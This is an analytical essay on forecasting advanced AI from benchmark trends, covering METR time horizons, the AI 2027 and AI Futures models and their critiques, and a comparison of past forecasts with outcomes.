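Trends over very short periods are the easiest to misread, because two models are too few to distinguish one unusually good model from a change in the trend. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise in ECI between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from 12 hours, that gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours. METR measured roughly 16 hours, but its measurement is too uncertain to settle whether the 87-hour estimate is wrong.

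A combined series can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with the total revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total grew faster largely because Anthropic made up more of it. The slope of an AI record series can likewise change when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

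The blogger nostalgebraist applies similar reasoning to the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models caused the best ECI scores to start rising about twice as fast in 2024. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the frontier's pace did not double twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

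METR's findings count against part of this explanation. If Anthropic had sped up by putting far more compute into reinforcement learning, METR would probably have seen it in the compute data, which covered each type of training. But better training methods could have had the same effect without much extra compute. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role when the acceleration began, and it considers AI assistance the main cause only of the pace a year later.

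There is also reason to expect gains from reinforcement learning to slow. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster progress since 2024 to a rapid increase in spending on this kind of training from a low starting level. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute triples, it would take up the whole budget after almost four years and could then only triple each year. The post predicted that horizons would go back to doubling more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the total.

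Slower growth in experience would then flatten the trend, as in a practice curve. The trend could behave differently if AI speeds up its own development, because each better model would add to the research effort that produces the next one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the acceleration by assuming that it compounds this way, and calls the result a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation requires the slope to keep rising, and so far there is only about a year of data on the steeper slope.

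These explanations imply different trends over the next few years. If Anthropic was catching up with a change that OpenAI had already made, its pace should stay roughly constant at the new level, and the same change should not double OpenAI's pace again. If a limited training budget drove the gains, both companies should slow down as reinforcement learning takes up more of their compute. If AI assistance is now the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, and other developers with comparable models should speed up too.

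## How benchmark trends are turned into dates for advanced AI

To turn a benchmark trend into a date, a forecaster must first decide what level of performance counts as advanced AI. The simplest method is to pick a time horizon and count the doublings needed to reach it. Other forecasters extend an index of many benchmarks, assume that growth keeps speeding up, or forecast the computing power and research that produce better models. Each method uses early data at a different point, so the learning-curve objection affects some methods more than others.

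### Counting doublings

If H₀ is the best model's horizon today, H is the threshold and D is the doubling time, then

waiting time = D × log₂(H/H₀)

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A month of work, about 167 hours, is 14 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. The table uses doubling times of 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, and 207 days, which is close to the seven months METR first estimated from all models since 2019.

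| Threshold | Doublings | At 89 days | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% reliability | 3.8 | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours), 50% | 7.4 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| One work-month, 80% | 7.1 | November 2027 | February 2030 |
| One work-year, 80% | 10.7 | September 2028 | March 2032 |

The 80% rows start from 1 hour 11 minutes, which is Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on the curve given earlier, and assume that the curve keeps its slope. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 3.3 doublings, almost as many as requiring a year of work instead of a month.

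The starting value matters less. Using Barry's adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours delays every date by about two months at the fast rate and four and a half months at the slow rate.

Early models affect the forecast only through the doubling time, but the effect is large. With all models since 2019 included, the 50% horizon reaches a work-year in April 2030. Dropping models from before 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days and a date of September 2028, and dropping those from before 2024 gives November 2027. Discarding the early data, as a critic might want to, therefore makes the forecast earlier.

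### Extending an index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it to forecast model scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. A straight line fitted to the models that set records at release rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line three years gave a score of about 4.4 in October 2028.

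Ho and colleagues then converted this score to a time horizon. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had also measured and checked it on the rest. With C as the score and the horizon in minutes, the formula is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because three years of growth from GPT-5 at 0.45 and 0.67 units a year gives 440 and 5,000 hours. The interval is therefore about two and a half months to two and a half years of working time. The central figure of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 11 weeks, for a score of 4.4.

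The ends of the interval depend only on the slope, so the interval seems to leave out errors in the conversion and any change in the trend. The trend appears to have changed in April 2024. On this scale, the slope was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards. Both values lie outside the interval for the single line's slope. Starting from GPT-5's score, the earlier slope gives a horizon of about 150 hours in October 2028, and the later slope gives about 6,200 hours.

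A forecaster who drops the early data gets the higher figure, but the case for dropping them is inconclusive. The paper's method falsely detected a break in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Epoch's later hindcasts also favoured a break and are better evidence.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its timing drew on models in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). These models forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

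Their simpler model extends METR's 80% horizon. It starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In that case, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings it includes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028.

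The forecasters disagreed about the threshold for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real work that takes the best people about six months, which he considered equivalent to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are easier and its workers slower.

| Threshold | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
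|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | December 2028 |

With steady doubling, the two thresholds are reached 28 months apart. With superexponential growth, they are reached eight months apart, so disagreement about what advanced AI requires changes the forecast date much less.

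These dates leave out the model's other steps, which add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, allow for companies having better AI systems than they release, and shorten the wait because AI speeds up AI research. This speedup makes even the "exponential" version faster than exponential. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from the model, with 80% intervals ending in 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic.

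### Why the doublings might get easier

The main argument for superexponential growth is that exponential growth can't produce an infinite time horizon by any finite date. An AI system that can do everything a human expert can, however long the task takes the human, has an infinite time horizon. If such a system is ever built, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR's original paper made the same point.

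A second argument, made in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, is that long tasks depend on a common set of skills. Doubling task length from one minute to two mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with nearly every long task.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disputed the first argument. The commenter wrote that a superhuman system needs a horizon longer than what one person could achieve in a lifetime, which is still finite. Even if the horizon does become infinite, the argument does not establish when growth starts to speed up, and growth could remain close to exponential until shortly before that point.

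Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be without first calculating what his answers implied. His estimates implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. The constant 10% is therefore too aggressive for short tasks by his own judgement, and may be too cautious for long ones.

By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially. It cites well-specified software tasks, on which an AI system can repeatedly test its work and correct mistakes. A curve based on such tasks, like one based on METR's, may give dates that are too early for the rest of AI research.

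### Running the AI 2027 curves backward

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. One objection was that the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever horizon it starts from, so even a system that could only do nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder within that time.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the system already is. This is a reasonable defence of the curve's shape, but it makes the forecast depend on the doubling time at the current horizon, which the recent data leave uncertain.

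titotal also ran the model backward over past data. The next table does this for the two basic curves, without any effect of AI on research. On the superexponential curve, each earlier doubling takes about 11% longer than the one after it.

| Model | Measured 80% horizon | Steady doubling | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2 s | 0.1 s | 4 s |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 8 s | 3.5 s | 19 s |

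The superexponential curve does much better for GPT-3, but the two curves miss GPT-3.5 by about the same factor in opposite directions. GPT-3 is therefore the only past data point in this comparison that supports the superexponential curve.

The full model did worse because of how it handled AI's help with research. Extended back to 2022, its formula implied that research ran at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in 2022–2024. With this formula included, the central superexponential curve did not match the historical horizons at all.

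The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to apply exponential growth only to the extra speed from AI, but the code applied it to the total speed. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have run at 1.87 times its normal speed, but the code set it to 3.06 times. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential curve fitted the earliest three models worse.

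The group admitted that the good fit was partly luck, because it had not tested the curve against past data before publication. Fixing the bug alone pushed the median date back by nine months. The fix and other corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The two sides also disagreed about how much weight to give early models. The graph published with AI 2027 left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and titotal objected that including them made the AI 2027 curve look worse. The AI Futures Project says it gives much less weight to models before GPT-3.5 because METR tested them on different kinds of tasks. That is a fair concern, but acting on it also discards the only model in the comparison above that supports superexponential growth. The group accepts that past data provide little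 evidence for such growth and relies mainly on the conceptual arguments.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* considers the criticism useful but says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. Even a close match would not show which forecast is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, that were almost indistinguishable over the past. By 2030, one had reached an infinite time horizon, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

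titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for its treatment of the data, without endorsing any of them. The table gives the dates at which they reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

| Curve | Treatment of early data | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Dismissed as too small to be valid | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027, with AI speeding up research | Not fitted to the full series | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
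| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Ignored | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually steepening | All used | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | All used | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | Recent rate, then a ceiling | Never | Never |

The gradually steepening curve and METR's exponential both use all the data but reach the 10-year threshold four years apart, so the date still depends on which curve is chosen.

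### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the AI 2027 models in December 2025. It predicted that full automation of coding would come three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because its forecast had AI speeding up research less before that point.

The new model forecasts effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) and ties the horizon to that, rather than directly to the calendar as before. It assumes that each doubling of the horizon needs a certain increase in the logarithm of effective compute. In Lifland's central estimate, the increase needed shrinks by 8% with each doubling. If investment slows, the forecast dates move later even though the relationship between effective compute and the horizon stays the same.

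According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the 8% alone can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this number well. It proposes a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and uses more direct measures, such as uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research.

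The forecast then no longer depends on the early horizon data or the shape of METR's curve. But a forecaster has to estimate uplift instead, and METR treated Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence. METR's simpler model also treats software engineering and choosing promising research as one skill. If AI improves much faster at software engineering, the model could predict near-complete automation too early.

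### Forecasting the causes of progress

A cause-based forecast predicts the inputs to AI development first and derives capability from them. Ho and colleagues provide a simple formula for doing this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the compute used to train the model, k is the gain from additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences between them mainly show the effect of compute. With the average k of 0.168, better methods added about 0.30 units a year.

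Compute accounts for the remaining 0.25 or so of the trend's 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to training compute growing 4.5-fold a year. If that growth fell to 1.5-fold, compute would add only 0.07 units a year, and the total would fall to 0.37. Starting again from GPT-5, the horizon in October 2028 would then be about 170 hours, compared with 1,300 hours if compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year.

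This addresses the version of the learning-curve objection in which the new event is AI development as a whole. A critic who thinks that progress depends on a temporary increase in spending can enter slower growth in compute and see how far the date moves. With a curve fitted only to dates, the critic could change only its shape. Including compute makes the argument about chip supply and budgets, and there is evidence on both outside the benchmark series.

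The method requires new assumptions. The formula assumes k is the same for small and large models, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may save more compute at larger scales. The example also assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly, which is probably too optimistic because researchers need compute to test ideas. Easy ideas may also run out, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun, in which case the learning-curve objection applies to b instead of C.

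Old data still affect the forecast because they determine k. With the Llama 3.1 family alone, k is 0.12 and better methods add 0.40 units a year. In the slow-compute example, dropping the two older families therefore raises the forecast from 170 hours to about 430. Ho and colleagues' estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year ranged from no change to a 50-fold reduction.

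Input errors can shift the forecasts of more complicated models just as far. The AI Futures Project says that correcting key parameters in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired much of the project's own work, moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

### Expert judgement

Experts can also state a date, using whatever trends they find relevant. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the median was 2060. For the full automation of labour, the median moved from 2164 to 2116 between the two surveys.

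These answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the later survey, the medians for the two similar-sounding goals are 69 years apart, and asking about the same goal in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can recalculate a survey median with the early benchmark results left out, because there is no formula for how respondents used them. However, experts can take account of obstacles that no benchmark measures.

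The formal models also involve a lot of judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model, which they preferred, starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, but had to assume its ceiling. titotal found that if they had fitted the ceiling too, scores would already have been close to it. The simulation used a date from each forecaster rather than using the fitted date directly.

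The model then adds the time needed to close several gaps between RE-Bench and real research, such as working in large codebases or without ready-made tests. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for reaching longer time horizons and about 25 months for the other gaps combined. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated about 13 months for time horizons and 62 months for the other gaps. They expected faster progress on time horizons, the part with a benchmark trend, but their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, four years later than Lifland's.

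## How forecasts from benchmark trends have turned out

Among published forecasts of AI benchmark results whose target dates have passed, the best-known from before 2025 were too low. In 2025 some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, but the trend METR published in March 2025 underestimated the best model of February 2026 by a factor of about four. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, but the size of this gap depends heavily on the success rate required.

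### Forecasts made before 2025

In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on two tests as of June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition problems, their median forecast was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. For MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the median was 57.1% and the outcome 67.5%. The best MATH score in 2021 was about 7%, so the forecasters expected it to almost double in ten months. Extending the low early scores would probably have given a worse forecast.

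AI experts did somewhat better than generalists in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. For one question, participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

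In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well past benchmark scores could be predicted from training compute instead of the date. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on a collection of difficult tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks. A real forecast would have another source of error, because the forecaster would have to predict how much compute developers will use.

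### METR's trend and the models that followed

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The best model it had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released in February 2025 and had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend from there gives 1 hour 42 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, the trend gives 2 hours 26 minutes, about half the measured value.

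By February 2026 the trend line had reached just over three hours, but METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Measurement uncertainty does not explain the miss, because the lower end of METR's interval was 5.3 hours. The line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, thirteen months after the model did. With Barry's lower estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, the gap would still have been about nine months.

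### Forecasters who departed from the trend

Some forecasters had expected faster progress in 2025 because AI companies were putting much more compute into reinforcement learning. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that an 8-hour horizon by that August had seemed plausible to him, though faster than his central estimate. GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes, so he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

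Greenblatt then forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate gives about 4 hours 50 minutes for February 2026, two-fifths of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. A commenter had asked him whether he was reading too much into a single model release, and results over the next six months suggest that he was. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that the speedup at Anthropic in October was about 2 times, with wide uncertainty.

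The AI 2027 scenario was too optimistic about two benchmark results in 2025. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared its forecasts with the results available that August. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 64% in April, when the scenario came out, to 85% by the end of August. The best score reached about 75%, roughly half the forecast rise. Part of the shortfall may have been unavoidable, since OpenAI's later audit implied that a system writing correct code for every task might score only about 84%.

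The commenters also looked at the scenario's graph of 80% time horizons, on which the superexponential curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, a few months behind the curve. The steady-doubling version of the forecast was more accurate. It started at 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four and a half months, which gives about 1 hour 20 minutes for February 2026, compared with about 1 hour 11 minutes for Opus 4.6.

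When the AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 predictions in early 2026, it estimated that the quantities it had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. But thezvi considers METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Both can be right, because the 65% estimate is about measured levels of performance, while METR's finding is about how much AI speeds up its own development.

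In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of that year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later and solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. In March, Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

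Cotra's January forecast may still prove more accurate than her revision. The old task suite cannot measure horizons much beyond 16 hours, so estimates for newer models depend on other data. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. This estimate is within Cotra's January range and well below 100 hours, but it relies on converting index scores into task lengths far outside the range where METR can check the conversion.

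### Extrapolation compared with judgement

The table lists these forecasts. Where it gives two horizons, the measured one comes from METR. Brackets show Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles or METR's 95% interval.

| Forecast | Distance | Predicted | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH | 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind: MMLU | 10 months | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
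| AI experts: Olympiad gold | 8 years | 2030 | 2025 | Too late |
| Superforecasters: Olympiad gold | 13 years | 2035 | 2025 | Too late |
| Seven-month doubling: GPT-5 | 5 months | 1 h 42 min | 2 h 17 min | Too low |
| Seven-month doubling: Opus 4.6 | 11 months | 3 h 5 min | 12 h (5.3–66 h) | Too low |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario: August 2025 | Within 2025 | 8 h | 2 h 17 min | Too high |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling: Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 4 h 50 min | 12 h (5.3–66 h) | Too low |
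| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified | 5 months | 85% | 75% | Too high |
| AI 2027 graph: 80% horizon of 4 h | 9 months | End of 2025 | Early 2026 | Too early |
| Steady doubling from AI 2027's models: 80% horizon | 11 months | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 11 min | Slightly high |
| Cotra: longest horizon at end of 2026 | 11 months | 24 h (15–40 h) | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Five months ahead, extrapolating the long trend missed GPT-5 by less than half a doubling, while the fast scenario missed by almost two. Eleven months ahead, the same extrapolation was two doublings too low. Greenblatt's 170-day forecast covered only six of those months and was 1.3 doublings too low.

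The steady-doubling forecast, also an extrapolation, was the most accurate for February 2026. It differed from METR's line mainly in using the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025, so the choice of years mattered more than the choice between extrapolation and judgement. The forecast was close partly by luck, since reasonable alternative ways of fitting METR's data change Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

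The learning-curve objection recommends giving less weight to the early data. That would have helped here, but only because the early slope was too shallow rather than too steep.

A combined index changed pace less than the horizons did. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. A forecaster who extended Epoch's slope from August 2025 would have been about three points too low after 14 months, which by Naam's rule of thumb is little more than half a doubling of the 80% horizon. However, Epoch's slope already includes results from part of that period, so this is not a clean test of a forecast.

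These comparisons provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead. METR's series has existed only since March 2025, and the longest-range forecasts in the table are answers to a single question about mathematics. People are also more likely to discuss a forecast that failed badly, so the table is not a fair sample of all forecasts.

### The same kind of AI at work

Forecasters also use these benchmarks to predict what AI will be able to do outside the tests. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". How useful it is for this depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the work AI would have to do.

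OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported monthly success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to AI agents in their own work. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

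OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with the same main title, extended the series to October. The first two rows below give the success rates from that update, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last two rows come from fitting METR's formula to those rates, placing each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

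| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the 80% horizons with the forecasts. His figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than METR-style projections, and his figure for Google is about 9 minutes, 41 times shorter. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He argues that the gap at OpenAI is also widening. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate.

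A constant gap would matter less than a growing one. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the time horizon on real work doubled every four months, as it does on METR's benchmark, it would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. If the real horizon grows more slowly, the lag keeps increasing, and dates forecast from the benchmark become much too early.

### Replies to the comparison

Much of Naam's result depends on requiring 80% success. In the table, the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months, while the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. A five-month doubling time is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original trend of seven months. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on two success rates. The 80% values are less reliable because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

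Horizons measured at high success rates are also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes, and one request in ten is impossible for any system because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. Its measured 50% horizon falls by about a third, to 8 hours 16 minutes, and its 80% horizon by more than two-thirds, to 22 minutes. Naam allowed for such requests in the OpenAI figure, but nobody knows exactly how common they are.

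Real tasks can also be harder than test tasks of the same length, because METR's human times come from people new to the project. Naam allows a factor of ten for this, which is too little to account for a 33-fold gap, but the gap is smaller at 50% success. Mythos Preview's horizon of roughly 16 hours is about seven times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data, which is within Naam's allowance. Todd's 30 to 40 hours would be 14 to 18 times as long, which exceeds it.

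Another reply is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and may choose harder ones as the models improve. Suppose agents first succeed on 40% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and later on 70% and 40%. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises from 25% to 55%. If researchers switch to delegating three hard tasks for every easy one, it rises only to 47.5%, which understates the improvement. But researchers could instead learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, and the overall rate would then overstate the improvement. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain part of its reported gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

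OpenAI's published success rates can't be used to distinguish changes in what researchers delegated from changes in what the models could do, because the rates are based on whatever tasks researchers asked for each month. A proper test would run old and new models on the same set of tasks.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. They succeeded on 35% of attempts to launch training runs and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. That last category is programming, as are most of METR's tasks. Different task lengths may explain some of the variation, but there are evidently large differences within software work that a single time horizon for software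 doesn't show.

### Marcus's objection about reliability

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also disputed that the model had outgrown METR's tasks, arguing that it still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success.

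One answer is that a stricter reliability requirement shifts the curve without changing its slope. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher rates. If that holds, a forecaster who needs reliable AI can use the same trend and allow time for a few more doublings.

The fitted curves do not clearly support this at very high success rates. Epoch AI estimated from METR's 2025 data that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was one hour at 50% success, about 15 minutes at 80% and under a minute at 99%. The next table extends Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, and the one given earlier for Opus 4.6, to higher success rates.

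| Success rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 15 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 95% | 3 min | 5 min |
| 99% | 36 s | 20 s |

In the table, the estimated 50% horizon rose twelvefold in a year while the estimated 99% horizon fell. The fall is probably not real, because the 99% estimates depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and a few faulty tasks can change them greatly. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, the table shows that rapid growth at 50% is weak evidence of rapid growth at 99%, which supports Marcus's objection.

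People also fail some of these tasks. Epoch AI notes that the people METR hired succeeded on about half of the hour-long tasks. Many of their failures had causes that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early, so their success rate is a poor measure of what a motivated expert can do. Even so, it makes 99% a demanding standard for long tasks.

Reliability also matters less when someone can easily check the result. A programmer who can recognise a bad solution in a minute may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, but an agent that sends messages directly to customers needs to be far more reliable.

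Marcus also warns against assuming that growth will continue just because it has so far. He lists possible causes of a slowdown, including shortages of energy and chips, but gives no date, so the warning does not help a forecaster choose between two years of further growth and ten. He also made a more specific prediction, that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online work.

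### What a correct forecast leaves open

Someone who had correctly predicted Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have known roughly how it would perform on self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, which is useful for planning similar work or deciding which tests to build next. They still could not have judged from the horizon alone whether the model could do a particular job. In 2025, METR wrote that models with horizons of about an hour could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how its measure related to real-world effects.

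Short tasks such as answering email can remain difficult to automate, even though most messages take a person much less than an hour and models write fluently. Epoch AI points out that a model answering an email about a job may lack information about whether its user wants the job, the user's schedule, or what the user and the sender discussed last week. A model with a longer time horizon would not have this information either. Companies may need to change how they record and share it before a model can do the work.

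Progress in one field can also be a poor predictor of progress in others. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu suggesting that a time horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but a forecaster who correctly predicted progress in computer chess could still have learned almost nothing about when computers would write useful software.

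A higher score doesn't show how much more useful a model is. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores are mostly good for ranking models, and that a small gain in score can accompany either a huge gain in capability or a trivial one. Even a low success rate at making scientific breakthroughs could be transformative. An accurate forecast of a model's score can therefore still lead people to greatly overestimate or underestimate the model's practical effect.

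The benchmark may sometimes understate what a model can accomplish. Cotra points out that people usually divide months-long projects into smaller tasks and share them among a team. If AI agents could do the same, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months and require an understanding of the whole, but it might work for many software projects.

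In an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The sample was small, the respondents build the technology, and the choice was hypothetical. The poll is still evidence that a model too unreliable to work alone can be valuable to an expert who supervises it, even when its 80% horizon on the expert's own work is measured in minutes.
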